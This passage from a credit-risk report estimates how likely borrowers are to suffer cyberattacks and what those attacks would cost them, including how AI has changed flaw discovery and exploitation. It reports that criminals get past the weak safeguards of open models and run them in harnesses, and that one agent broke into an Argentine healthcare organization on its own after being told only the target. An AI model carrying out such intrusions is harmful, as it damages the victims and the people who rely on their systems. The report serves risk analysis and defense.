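or about 30 percent. But the years aren't independent if past victims run a higher risk. Take 1,000 issuers with no previous attacks, and suppose that attackers hit 70 of them every year. In the second year, there are 930 issuers with a clean record and 70 past victims. If each past victim runs 4.5 times the risk of the others, about 18 of that year's 70 attacks will fall on past victims and only 52 on new ones. Repeating the calculation for five years gives about 235 distinct victims, where independence would give 304. The number of attacks is the same, but fewer organizations suffer them. By the fifth year an issuer with a clean record has a 4 percent chance of an attack, and a past victim has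 an 18 percent chance.

The incidents in the 2023 study were even more concentrated. About two thirds of the affected companies had only one incident in the whole period, while 46 companies, or 3 percent of those affected, had ten or more each and accounted for a third of all incidents.

An attack may itself make the next one more likely, because the intruders kept a stolen password or learned that the victim pays ransoms. Or the same companies may keep suffering attacks because they were already large, well known or badly defended before the first one. The difference matters to a lender because a thorough clean-up would bring the risk back down in the first case but change little in the second. The counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

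### Incidents that nobody discloses

All these rates depend on incidents becoming public, and many don't. Stone reports that Moody's found 54 percent of European companies had reported a cyberattack to their board, but only 11 percent had reported one publicly. If the same ratio applied to rated issuers, the true rate of attack would be about 34 percent a year instead of 7. That is too high for damaging attacks, because boards also hear about attacks that did little harm, and a company can hardly hide a week-long shutdown from its customers. Even so, S&P Global thinks many incidents at the companies it rates go undisclosed. Official records can also omit serious disruptions. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* describes a count based on news reports and announcements, which included attacks that hospitals never reported to the federal government.

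Underreporting also distorts comparisons. An industry with strict disclosure rules will seem to suffer more attacks than one without them, and Caro Rincon and Ordóñez acknowledge that this could explain some of the differences they found between industries. A badly defended company may also fail to notice an intruder. It then appears in the data as a company with weak security and no incident, which makes security look less important than it is.

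Trends are just as hard to read. According to S&P Global, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies since December 2023 to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, so a rise in counts after that date partly reflects better reporting. CFO Dive reported that Moody's cited University of Maryland data in which attacks grew by an average of 26 percent a year from 2017 to 2023, which would be a fourfold increase. For the organizations that Moody's rates, however, Carrier Management reported in 2025 that attacks had fallen from a peak in 2020, though the past decade was still the worst on record. An analyst who needs a rate for rated issuers should use the second series, averaged over several years so that 2020 doesn't dominate.

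### Adjusting the rate for one borrower

The estimate should start with the rate for organizations of similar size, industry and location. Bitsight sells a score of this kind, called Implied Cyber Threat. Moody's *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics* presents it as an addition to a company's own security rating. An analyst without access to the score can use the coefficients from the 2023 study to adjust the general rate.

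Suppose the manufacturer with the forgotten test machine has twice the sales of a typical issuer and a Bitsight rating 50 points lower. A rate of 7 percent means odds of 0.075. Multiplying by 1.4 for size and 1.15 for the rating gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent a year. If the manufacturer has never suffered an attack, the calculation should start from 5 or 6 percent, and the probability falls to 8 or 9 percent.

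Multiplying the 11 percent by 4.5 would be a mistake if the manufacturer had suffered an attack before. The result, nearly 50 percent, would count large size and weak security twice, because both are probably among the reasons past victims suffer more attacks. The analyst should also avoid adding a separate penalty for the manufacturer's three old KEVs, since the Bitsight rating already reflects visible flaws.

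The analyst also has to ask about defenses that scans miss. In Moody's 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 issuers, as Carrier Management reports, 78 percent backed up their data daily, and 75 percent required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for every application. Fourteen percent had never reviewed the security of their software suppliers. Only 22 percent of the issuers Moody's approached replied, and those may be the better organized ones. The survey measured how common these practices are, not how much they reduce risk, so it can't supply another multiplier, but knowing which defenses an organization has can help the analyst choose within a range. For the manufacturer, that range runs from about 3 percent a year, if most attacks are harmless and it has a clean record, to about 11 percent, if the 7 percent base rate already counts only damaging attacks. Missing backups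 or an unprotected login would be a good reason to use the upper end.

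## Judging how far AI raises the danger

The manufacturer's estimate of 3 to 11 percent a year is based mostly on attacks made before criminals had capable AI agents, so an analyst has to decide how far to raise it. AI can find more flaws, shorten the time before attackers use them, and make each attempt cheaper. It can also help defenders. Of these effects, the discovery of flaws changed most visibly in 2026. But the AI-assisted attacks that agencies reported that autumn mostly used familiar weaknesses, which suggests that cheaper attacks are a greater danger to borrowers for now than newly discovered flaws.

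### More flaws, and more work for defenders

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited number of organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos, but kept it from the general public because of the damage attackers could do with it. Under a program called Project Glasswing, the largest US banks were among the first organizations to use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. By May, when Moody's discussed the model in the report on banks, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws on its own, across every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI had released a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group a week after Anthropic released Mythos.

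The public catalog of vulnerabilities also gained more than 72,800 entries between January and September 2026, up 106 percent on the same months of 2025, according to Moody's figures in Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*. That is about 50 percent more than in all of 2025, and nearly 15,000 of the entries came in September alone. Microsoft's patch releases have reached record sizes. In November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

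Not all of this growth means software has become more dangerous. Most flaws existed before anyone found them, and a flaw that a security researcher finds first can be fixed before criminals learn of it. But AI also creates flaws. In March, Moody's cited research by the security company Veracode in which AI models introduced a known type of flaw in 45 percent of coding tasks.

For a borrower, the immediate effect is more work. Suppose a security team can install 400 fixes a month and 400 arrive. If 800 start arriving and the team doesn't grow, its backlog rises by 400 a month and reaches 3,600 after nine months. The team can still protect the company if it picks the right 400 each month, because criminals use only a small fraction of flaws, but it has more chances to pick wrongly. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer,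 Ollie Whitehouse, told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

Hurried patching can also disrupt a business. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions outages in the US that appear to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. A borrower could therefore lose revenue because AI found flaws, even if no criminal attacked it.

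Many of the flaws that AI tools report don't exist. Before 2025, about 15 percent of the reports that reached the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, led to a confirmed vulnerability. Moody's reported in March that the share had since fallen to about 5 percent. The number of reports the developers had to check for each real flaw rose from about seven to twenty, so in January they stopped paying for reports.

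AI's false reports of flaws hurt defenders more than attackers, so they are a weak reason to worry less about AI. An attacker can try a supposed flaw on a target and move on if nothing happens, but a developer has to check each report or risk missing a real flaw. The results also depend on who uses the tools. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, credits AI with helping experienced contributors find and fix more than 100 genuine problems.

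A better reason for calm is that exploiting a flaw takes more than finding it. Moody's pointed out in May that an attacker must still find a route to the vulnerable machine, gain the necessary access and make the exploit work. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of discoveries.

This argument has weakened as AI has also become better at exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, a model has to find a planted flaw and exploit it to retrieve a hidden token. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that Mythos passed 68.6 percent of the expert-level tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4 percent. In longer simulations, both models took over an entire network in some attempts.

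On December 1, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Planted flaws make a test easier than a real break-in because they guarantee there is something to find. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

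Time to exploit is the number of days between a flaw's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, put the average at 745 days in 2020, 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, gave a figure of minus seven days in 2026.

The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers can be negative, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before the public knows about it. Suppose they use one flaw 40 days before its disclosure, a second 5 days after and a third 14 days after. The average is (−40 + 5 + 14) / 3, or −7 days. If a researcher leaves out the first flaw, the average rises to 9.5 days.

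That choice probably explains much of the gap between the two companies' figures. Moody's notes that Flashpoint's average covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which apparently excludes flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. Mandiant's average must include some of those flaws, or it couldn't be negative. The two figures therefore don't form a single trend from 44 days to minus seven.

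AI can't explain most of the fall in Flashpoint's figures either. The average had already dropped to 115 days by 2024, before AI agents were much use to criminals. Flashpoint's researchers attributed the decline to attackers relying more on public disclosures and less on exploits they wrote themselves. Some of the fall could also come from how the company groups its data. If it sorts flaws by year of disclosure, exploitation will look faster in recent years than it was, because attackers haven't yet exploited the flaws that will take them longest.

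Even so, shorter times matter a great deal to organizations that need three months to patch. If half of KEVs close in 87 days, as Moody's found, and the rate of closure is constant, the share still open after *t* days is

(1/2)^(*t* / 87)

Under the same assumption, a flaw that is still open stays open for another 126 days on average, however old it is (87 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Multiplying this by the share still open gives the average time a flaw stays open after attackers start using it. The 11-day row uses the figure Attar and Habib gave in November.

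| Time to exploit | KEVs still open at first exploitation | Average days open after that, counting all KEVs |
|---|---|---|
| 745 days | 0.3% | less than 1 |
| 115 days | 40% | 50 |
| 44 days | 70% | 88 |
| 11 days | 92% | 115 |
| 0 days | 100% | 126 |

On these numbers, organizations used to fix nearly all flaws before attackers exploited them, and now fix hardly any in time. The table also shows that further acceleration can do only limited harm. If the time before attacks begin fell from 44 days to zero, average exposure would rise by about 40 percent. If attacks begin before a patch exists, each extra day of secret use adds one day of exposure, which faster patching can't remove.

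Security teams fix many KEVs within days and leave a few for more than a year, so the true share still open after 745 days is probably higher than the 0.3 percent that a constant rate gives. Moody's starts its 87-day count when Bitsight first detects a flaw, which may be well after disclosure. The calculation also applies recent patching speeds to 2020, when teams may have patched at a different pace.

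The averages also don't show how much the time to exploitation varies between flaws, which matters even more. Suppose attackers exploited half of all flaws on the day of disclosure and the other half 1,490 days later. The average would be 745 days, but about 50 percent of KEVs would still be open at first exploitation, not 0.3 percent. If attackers then sped up, exploiting half at once and half after 88 days, the average would fall to 44 days and the share would rise to about 75 percent. The danger would have grown by half instead of more than two hundredfold. An analyst should therefore rely on the table for the direction of the change, not its size.

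The first exploitation of a vulnerability may be an attack on someone other than the borrower. A shorter time to exploit lengthens the period in which the borrower can be attacked, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many attackers are looking for targets and how many targets each can reach.

The PHP2Shell flaws, which became public in October 2026, are an example of a negative time to exploit. They affect PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Moody's, as reported by Actuarial Post, described an apparent attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out. A company that installed the patches within an hour of their release would still have been open to attack for those four days. Leroy Terrelonge of Moody's said the case illustrated how AI can reduce the expertise and effort needed to turn a flaw into a working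 attack.

### Cheaper attacks and the open-weight gap

AI agents can repeat the same search for weaknesses across thousands of systems, where a human attacker could study only a few. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change their goals. For a lender, that means more of the same kinds of losses, such as losses from ransomware and stolen data.

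How far the cost of an attack falls depends on which models criminals can get. Developers can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts when a model runs on their own servers, but not when criminals download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Moody's forecast therefore relies on open-weight models staying close behind the most capable ones.

In its first public estimate of this gap, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. On AISI's short tasks, the June 2026 model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, in February. On the longer simulations, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

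If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with the abilities Mythos had in April would appear between August and November 2026, and one that could solve AISI's hardest simulation would appear by about July 2027. These dates are rough because they extrapolate from a measurement of one model, and a model that matches another on tests may be worse at real attacks. But a lender that buys a five-year bond shouldn't count on developers' restrictions to protect the borrower for more than a small part of its term.

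According to a more cautious assessment published in July by the online magazine Lawfare, criminals couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but such models were already speeding up experts' work. The article also described a single hacker who had used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies.

By November, some attackers needed less expertise. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many use older open models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. They run these models inside a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and can call in a person when necessary. One attacker named a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked an agent for a way in, without telling it how to look for one.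 The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

These cases make it less important whether open-weight models ever catch up completely. A criminal doesn't need the best model to find a flaw that has been public for a year, and a harness can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings. Criminals can also buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

Lower attack costs matter most for borrowers once too small or obscure to attract attention. In the invented ransom-threshold example, cutting the cost of an attempt tenfold made victims worth attacking for a tenth of the ransom. The same reasoning applies to obscure machines within a large company. The manufacturer's forgotten test machine may have gone 400 days without an attack because no intruder had looked for it. The NCSC warned in November that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed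 for years.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same models, with the advantages that they have their own source code and network plans and can start before a product goes on sale. Moody's considers designing software to be secure from the start the most durable way to reduce the risk from flaws, and AI can support that work. AI tools can check each change as programmers write it, explain a flaw and suggest a safer version, which avoids having to patch thousands of customers' machines later. The thousand Linux fixes in a month are a benefit of AI as well as a burden, because each one removes a flaw that an attacker might have found.

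The difficulty is installing the fixes. In May, Moody's noted that the new models didn't supply ready-to-use remedies and that banks still had to install fixes without disrupting interdependent systems. Companies with modern software and short development cycles can do this faster. A bank with a decades-old core system may learn of more flaws without being able to repair them any sooner.

Defenders also have less freedom to make mistakes. An attacker loses little if an agent fails a hundred times, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system could do as much harm as an intruder. The NCSC accepts in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, though it thinks they can still do a lot with it. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, describes the agency's plan for "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents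 that contain attacks as they happen.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't mature enough to rely on. The longer term could be better. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. A lender could still lose money if an attack ruined its borrower before conditions improved, so an analyst should count only the defenses that the borrower already has.

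### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October, Moody's analysts knew of no documented criminal campaign on the scale of the break-ins during AI developers' tests. Governments reported several waves of attacks over the next seven weeks.

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Criminals were using programs that security professionals had built to test defenses, along with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission the month before (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The effects on victims ranged from outages to intruders taking control of systems.

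Moody's gave no count of the attacks, but figures from Japan suggest how large an increase could be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't show how many. The number of separate attacks may also have grown much less than eightfold, because a break-in at one shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports. Still, the surge fits Moody's finding that Japanese issuers had the most old KEVs of any advanced economy.

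The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI didn't name the victims or the attackers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organizations.

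These reports are strong evidence that criminals already use AI. They are less useful for estimating how much the risk has grown, because none of them includes an estimate of how many of the victims would have been attacked without AI, and because agencies are looking harder for signs of AI than they were a year ago. An attack that ends in a blocked login or a short outage also matters much less to a lender than one that stops production for a month.

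The NCSC also gave reasons for reassurance. It saw no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical criminal group would otherwise lack. The agency said good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The attacks also left many traces for defenders to notice, because the agents tried everything in quick succession.

That supports Moody's view of who is most at risk. If ordinary precautions stop most AI-assisted attacks, the extra risk falls mainly on organizations that don't take them. But many organizations still don't, though they have known for years that they should. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only about a quarter of their KEVs in 2025, before the surge in new flaws. The NCSC's statement also covers only attacks the agency knows about, and noisy attacks are the easiest to detect. The agency warned that future tools may be stealthier.

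According to the FBI, AI agents can quickly combine several minor errors in a system's settings to gain full control of it, and can use stolen passwords as soon as they find them. A scan for KEVs would miss both the settings errors and the stolen passwords, so a borrower with an excellent patching record could still be an easy target for the kind of attack that agencies reported that autumn.

### Adjusting the estimate for one borrower

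Since nobody has measured how much AI multiplies the chance of a damaging attack, an analyst has to work with scenarios. In a moderate scenario, AI doubles break-ins that start with an exploited flaw and leaves the rest unchanged. In Verizon's data, 31 percent of break-ins started that way, so the total would rise by 31 percent. The manufacturer's range of 3 to 11 percent a year would become about 4 to 14 percent. If AI doubled break-ins by every route, including stolen passwords, the range would be 6 to 22 percent.

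Applying the same multiplier to every borrower would be a mistake if most of the extra attacks succeed against weak defenses. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are well defended and have a 4 percent chance of a successful attack each year, while the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average is 7 percent. If AI doubles the risk for the weak half only, the average rises to 12 percent, an increase of about 70 percent. A bank that raised every estimate by 70 percent would put the well-defended borrowers at nearly 7 percent instead of 4, and the others at 17 percent instead of 20.

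Suppliers complicate this division. Among rated organizations that had a cyber incident, the share affected through a third party rose from 19 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025, according to Moody's research cited by Actuarial Post. A well-defended company may therefore deserve some increase too, especially if it depends on a few suppliers that patch slowly.

A bank also has to consider how many of its borrowers could be attacked at once. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) raises this concern for insurers, and lenders have the same problem when many borrowers run the same software. Moody's initially judged that many separate groups were exploiting PHP2Shell, which made a single, simultaneous disaster less likely. But a bank that treats its borrowers' risks as independent will still underestimate the chance of a very bad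 year.

The manufacturer has more old flaws than its peers and had an unmonitored test machine, so the analyst has little reason to place it in the well-defended half. If its backups and logins are also poor, 14 percent a year would be a reasonable working figure, with 22 percent as a bad case.

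## Estimating the loss and whether the borrower could absorb it

A lender can conclude little from a 14 percent chance of a damaging attack without an estimate of what the attack would cost. At large companies, most of the cost is usually business lost while systems are down. Whether lenders suffer often depends less on the size of the loss than on how much debt the company already has and how quickly it can find cash.

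### The costs in the order they arrive

A serious attack can produce bills for years, in roughly this order:

1. Lost business begins as soon as systems stop. The company can't make or sell its products, but it still has to pay wages and rent.
2. Response costs follow within days. They include investigators, lawyers, overtime and replacement equipment.
3. A ransom, if the company decides to pay one, usually falls due within days or weeks.
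4. Legal claims and fines can take a year or more to settle.
5. Lost customers reduce income gradually, as they switch to competitors or let contracts lapse.

Lost business is normally the largest cost of a cyber incident. According to Investment Executive, Moody's cited a study of insurance claims from companies with at least $2 billion in annual revenue, in which business interruption made up an average of 72 percent of an incident's cost. Claims data probably omit some slower losses, since insurers rarely cover the loss of customers who leave two years later.

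Ransoms come second in Moody's ranking but seldom ruin a company, because an attacker who asks for too much may get nothing. Criminals often use stolen files to find out the victim's revenue and insurance cover before they name a price, so a generous policy can attract a higher demand. Suppose an outage costs a company $9 million a week and paying would end it two weeks sooner. Unless the criminals also threaten to publish its data, the company would lose money by paying more than $18 million, and it would rebuild from backups if they demanded $50 million. Victims also tend to negotiate the price down.

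Legal costs are harder to predict. The credit bureau Equifax lost the data of 145 million Americans in 2017. Two years later it paid $690 million to resolve lawsuits and investigations, and spent $1.5 billion over three years on better security, CFO Brew reports. In the European Union, a fine under privacy law can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $80 million for a company with $2 billion in revenue. But Habib, Altberg and colleagues (2022), analysts at S&P Global Ratings, found that fines had rarely been large relative to the finances of the companies fined.

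Customers don't always leave after a breach. Attackers stole tens of millions of people's records from the American phone company T-Mobile in 2021, yet in the second quarter of 2022 it lost a smaller share of its contract phone customers than ever before. By contrast, after attackers hid malicious code in updates to a product of the software company SolarWinds in 2020, S&P forecast that its renewal rate would drop from a little over 90 percent to a little over 80. One likely reason is that SolarWinds' customers had to worry about the product itself, while T-Mobile's phones worked as before.

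### Three attacks in the companies' accounts

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata group, announced on September 2, 2025, that it had been hit by a cyberattack and had shut down all its systems worldwide. JLR (2025) reported that its factories began to reopen on October 8, after about five weeks. The company booked £196 million of costs from the incident in the quarter that ended in September. These included the cost of restoring systems and suppliers' claims over the halted production, according to Autocar Professional's *Cyber attack pushes JLR into £485m quarterly loss*.

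The lost business cost JLR far more. Figures in JLR's *Interim Report* (2025) imply that earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) fell from £616 million in the previous quarter to minus £78 million. If the attack caused the whole drop of £694 million, lost business made up 78 percent of the attack's cost that quarter. This is a rough estimate because JLR was also winding down its old Jaguar models, which reduced earnings, while US tariffs cost it £180 million less than in the previous quarter.

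JLR lost more cash after the factories reopened than while they were closed. Its free cash outflow was £791 million from July to September and £1.5 billion in the following three months, when it booked another £64 million of incident costs (JLR, 2026). This is probably partly because a carmaker that ships few cars in September collects little money in October, just as it has to start buying parts again. JLR's cash fell from £3.3 billion at the end of June to £1.9 billion at the end of December.

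JLR signed a £2 billion bridge loan less than three weeks after announcing the attack, and in October it secured a £1.5 billion loan guaranteed by the government's export credit agency. At the end of December it had £6.6 billion in cash and undrawn credit. Without the new facilities it would have had about £3.6 billion, so it could probably have survived without them, but with much less money to absorb a second shock.

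JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items was £14 million in the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion. JLR (2026) attributed the fall to tariffs, competition in China and the end of the old Jaguar models as well as the attack, so the attack caused only part of it.

Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British retailer of food and clothing, suspended online orders from late April to early June 2025, though its shops stayed open. Click and collect didn't return until August. Profit before tax for the half year fell from £391.9 million to £3.4 million, according to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). Part of the loss came from food that went to waste or sold at a discount because staff had to allocate stock by hand. The clothing business was still clearing unsold seasonal stock months later.

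M&S estimated in May that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit, RTÉ (2025) reported. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) lists a further £131.3 million of direct costs, of which £109.3 million went on restoring systems and most of the rest on lawyers and other advisers. On these figures, lost business was about 70 percent of the total, very close to the average Moody's cited.

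M&S's adjusted profit of £671.4 million could mislead a hurried reader because it includes a £100 million insurance payment but not the direct costs. Including those costs would have reduced the figure to about £540 million, compared with £881.1 million the year before. Even so, M&S raised its dividend and ended the year with cash and investments that exceeded its debt, excluding leases, by £338.2 million.

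Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles payments between insurers and care providers. It discovered an attack on February 21, 2024, and took some services offline. The direct response cost $2.2 billion that year and the total impact was $3.1 billion, according to the investment site Zacks. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that UnitedHealth's finance chief put the business disruption at nearly $1 billion. That is about 30 percent of the total impact, so an analyst shouldn't apply the 72 percent average to every company.

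CBS News (2025) reported that UnitedHealth's profit fell by 36 percent to $14.4 billion in 2024, partly because of the attack. The attack accounted for less than two fifths of that drop of about $8 billion, even when its cost is counted before tax.

| | JLR | M&S | Change Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | No production for about five weeks | No online orders for about six weeks | Some payment services offline from February 21, 2024 |
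| Direct costs | £260 million over two quarters | £131 million | $2.2 billion |
| Lost business (rough) | £700 million in the first quarter affected | £300 million | Nearly $1 billion |
| Resources | £6.6 billion in cash and undrawn credit, September 2025 | Over £1.6 billion in cash and undrawn credit, September 2025 | $24.2 billion in cash from the parent's operations in 2024 |

### A four-week outage at the manufacturer

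Suppose the manufacturer with the forgotten test machine has revenue of $2.0 billion, EBITDA of $240 million and debt of $720 million. Its leverage, which is debt divided by yearly EBITDA, is 3.0. An attack stops 60 percent of its sales for four weeks. On each dollar of lost sales it saves 60 cents in materials and other costs, so it loses a margin of 40 cents. The lost earnings are

$2,000 million × (4 / 52) × 0.60 × 0.40 = $36.9 million

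Response costs add $20 million, and the company pays no ransom. The total loss of $56.9 million is 2.8 percent of its revenue, which is severe but believable. Habib and colleagues examined simulations of very bad attacks, with a probability of less than 1 percent, and found average losses ranging from under 1 percent of revenue in some sectors to over 4 percent in others.

If the company borrows to cover the whole loss *L*, its debt rises by *L* while its EBITDA for the year falls by *L*:

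leverage = (720 + *L*) / (240 − *L*)

With *L* at 56.9, leverage rises to about 4.2. An insurance payment of $25 million would reduce the loss to $31.9 million and leverage to about 3.6. The result is sensitive to the length of the outage and to whether customers wait:

| Scenario | Loss | Leverage that year |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3.0 |
| Four-week outage, no insurance | $56.9 million | 4.2 |
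| The same, with $25 million of insurance | $31.9 million | 3.6 |
| The same without insurance, but half the lost sales arrive later | $38.5 million | 3.8 |
| All sales stop for five weeks, no insurance | $96.9 million | 5.7 |

Most of this damage is temporary. If earnings return to $240 million the next year and the company still owes the extra $56.9 million, leverage falls back to about 3.2. But if customers left for good and sales stayed 5 percent lower, yearly EBITDA would be $40 million lower and leverage would stay near 3.9. An analyst should therefore examine whether customers could easily switch suppliers at least as carefully as the cost of the outage.

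At the working figure of 14 percent a year, the expected loss would be about $8 million a year if every damaging attack were this bad, but many are milder. Moody's reported that victims stopped 44 percent of ransomware attempts in 2025 before the criminals encrypted anything, up from 27 percent in 2024, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cyber Risk Outlook* (2026). Companies with 3,000 to 5,000 employees did worse: criminals encrypted their data in 65 percent of incidents. A lender still shouldn't rely on the average loss, because a company that could easily afford $8 million every year might fail if it had to find $57 million in one month.

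### How a loss becomes a shortage of cash

Liquidity is the cash and committed credit that a company can draw on immediately. With enough liquidity, a company can absorb a large loss and repair its finances over several years, but an otherwise sound company can miss a payment if it has too little. By 2024, Moody's had counted 19 downgrades after cyber incidents, and it cited low liquidity as one reason for 10 of them.

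The shortage of cash can be much larger than the loss. Suppose the manufacturer's customers pay after 30 days, it pays its suppliers after 60, and all its savings during the outage come from buying less. In the month after the outage, customers pay $92.3 million less than usual, the value of the sales it missed. But the company still has to pay for materials it bought before the attack. Its payments to suppliers don't fall until a month later, when they drop by $55.4 million. At the worst point, including the response costs, it has $112.3 million less cash than it would have had without the attack, about twice its final loss.

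The manufacturer would have enough money to cover the disruption if it had $60 million in cash and a $100 million credit line. If its cash and credit totaled $100 million, it would run out in the second month, even though its loss would be only $56.9 million. An insurance payment might arrive too late to help.

The manufacturer might also be unable to draw on its credit line when it most needs the cash. Many bank loans include a covenant, a condition that leverage must stay below a set level. If the limit were 4.0, an uninsured outage would take the manufacturer over it, and its banks could refuse to lend more until they had negotiated new terms. An analyst should check a credit line's conditions before counting it as liquidity.

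### Why size matters

A small company usually has fewer sites and products to fall back on, and its response costs don't shrink in proportion to its revenue. Suppose the manufacturer, a smaller company and a larger one, all invented, start with leverage of 3.0 and EBITDA equal to 12 percent of revenue. The small company has a single plant, so the same four-week outage stops all its sales, and it spends $4 million on investigators and new equipment. The large company loses the same amount as the manufacturer, because the attackers reach only one of its divisions.

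| Revenue | Loss | Loss as a share of EBITDA | Leverage after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $7.1 million | 59% | 8.8 |
| $2 billion | $56.9 million | 24% | 4.2 |
| $20 billion | $56.9 million | 2% | 3.1 |

UnitedHealth belongs at the bottom of this table. The attack on Change Healthcare cost more than the manufacturer's yearly revenue, but less than 1 percent of UnitedHealth's, which was $400.3 billion in 2024 (UnitedHealth Group, 2025). T-Mobile also absorbed a $350 million settlement without serious difficulty. Travelex, a heavily indebted British currency exchange company, was much less able to absorb a loss. An attack at the start of 2020 and the first effects of COVID-19 together cut its EBITDA for the quarter by £25 million, and S&P had downgraded it by early March. The effect of the attack alone can't be separated from that of the pandemic.

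Large companies can also raise money in an emergency, as JLR did with its £2 billion bridge loan. Few banks would lend to a small parts maker while its systems were still down.

A small company can run short of cash because of an attack on a company it does business with. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that classifies major incidents, estimated that the JLR attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, including suppliers and dealers. JLR (2025) responded to the attack by offering to pay qualifying suppliers up to 120 days early.

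The Change Healthcare attack similarly left thousands of care providers unable to get authorization or payment from insurers, US senators Wyden and Warren wrote in a letter to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth lent providers $9.0 billion in 2024 and was repaid $4.5 billion that year and $1.7 billion in 2025, according to cash-flow figures on edgar.tools. A lender to a clinic or a parts maker should therefore ask which single customer or payment processor could cut off the borrower's income, and how many weeks the borrower could last without it.

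### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance typically pays for response costs and lost earnings, but three kinds of terms reduce the payment.

Under a waiting period, cover for lost earnings starts only after systems have been down for a set time, often between several hours and a day. With a 12-hour wait, the manufacturer would lose about $0.7 million of cover, which hardly matters in a four-week outage but is half the cover in a one-day outage.

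A policy's limit matters far more in a long outage. If the manufacturer's policy has a $5 million deductible and a $25 million limit, the insurer pays $25 million and the company bears the other $31.9 million. Policies often set a lower limit for outages that begin at a supplier. SecureWorld reports that a one-day outage at a company's main cloud provider can cost about 1 percent of its annual revenue, or $20 million for the manufacturer. If the policy paid only $5 million for that outage, the company would bear the other $15 million.

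Exclusions are the hardest terms to judge in advance. Policies commonly exclude war, and many also exclude some attacks by foreign states, though it can take months to establish who was behind an attack. Some policies reduce the payment if the intruder used a flaw the company had left unpatched for too long. An insurer may also contest a claim if the company described its defenses inaccurately when it applied. The manufacturer's test machine, unpatched for 400 days, could give an insurer grounds both to reduce the payment and to contest the claim. The companies that Moody's worries about most may therefore have the least reliable insurance.

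M&S received £100 million from its insurance claim within about five months, which was soon enough to help with cash flow. But the payment covered less than a quarter of the roughly £430 million that the attack cost. An analyst should read the policy, or at least a summary from the broker, and test leverage with and without a payment.

### Falling premiums

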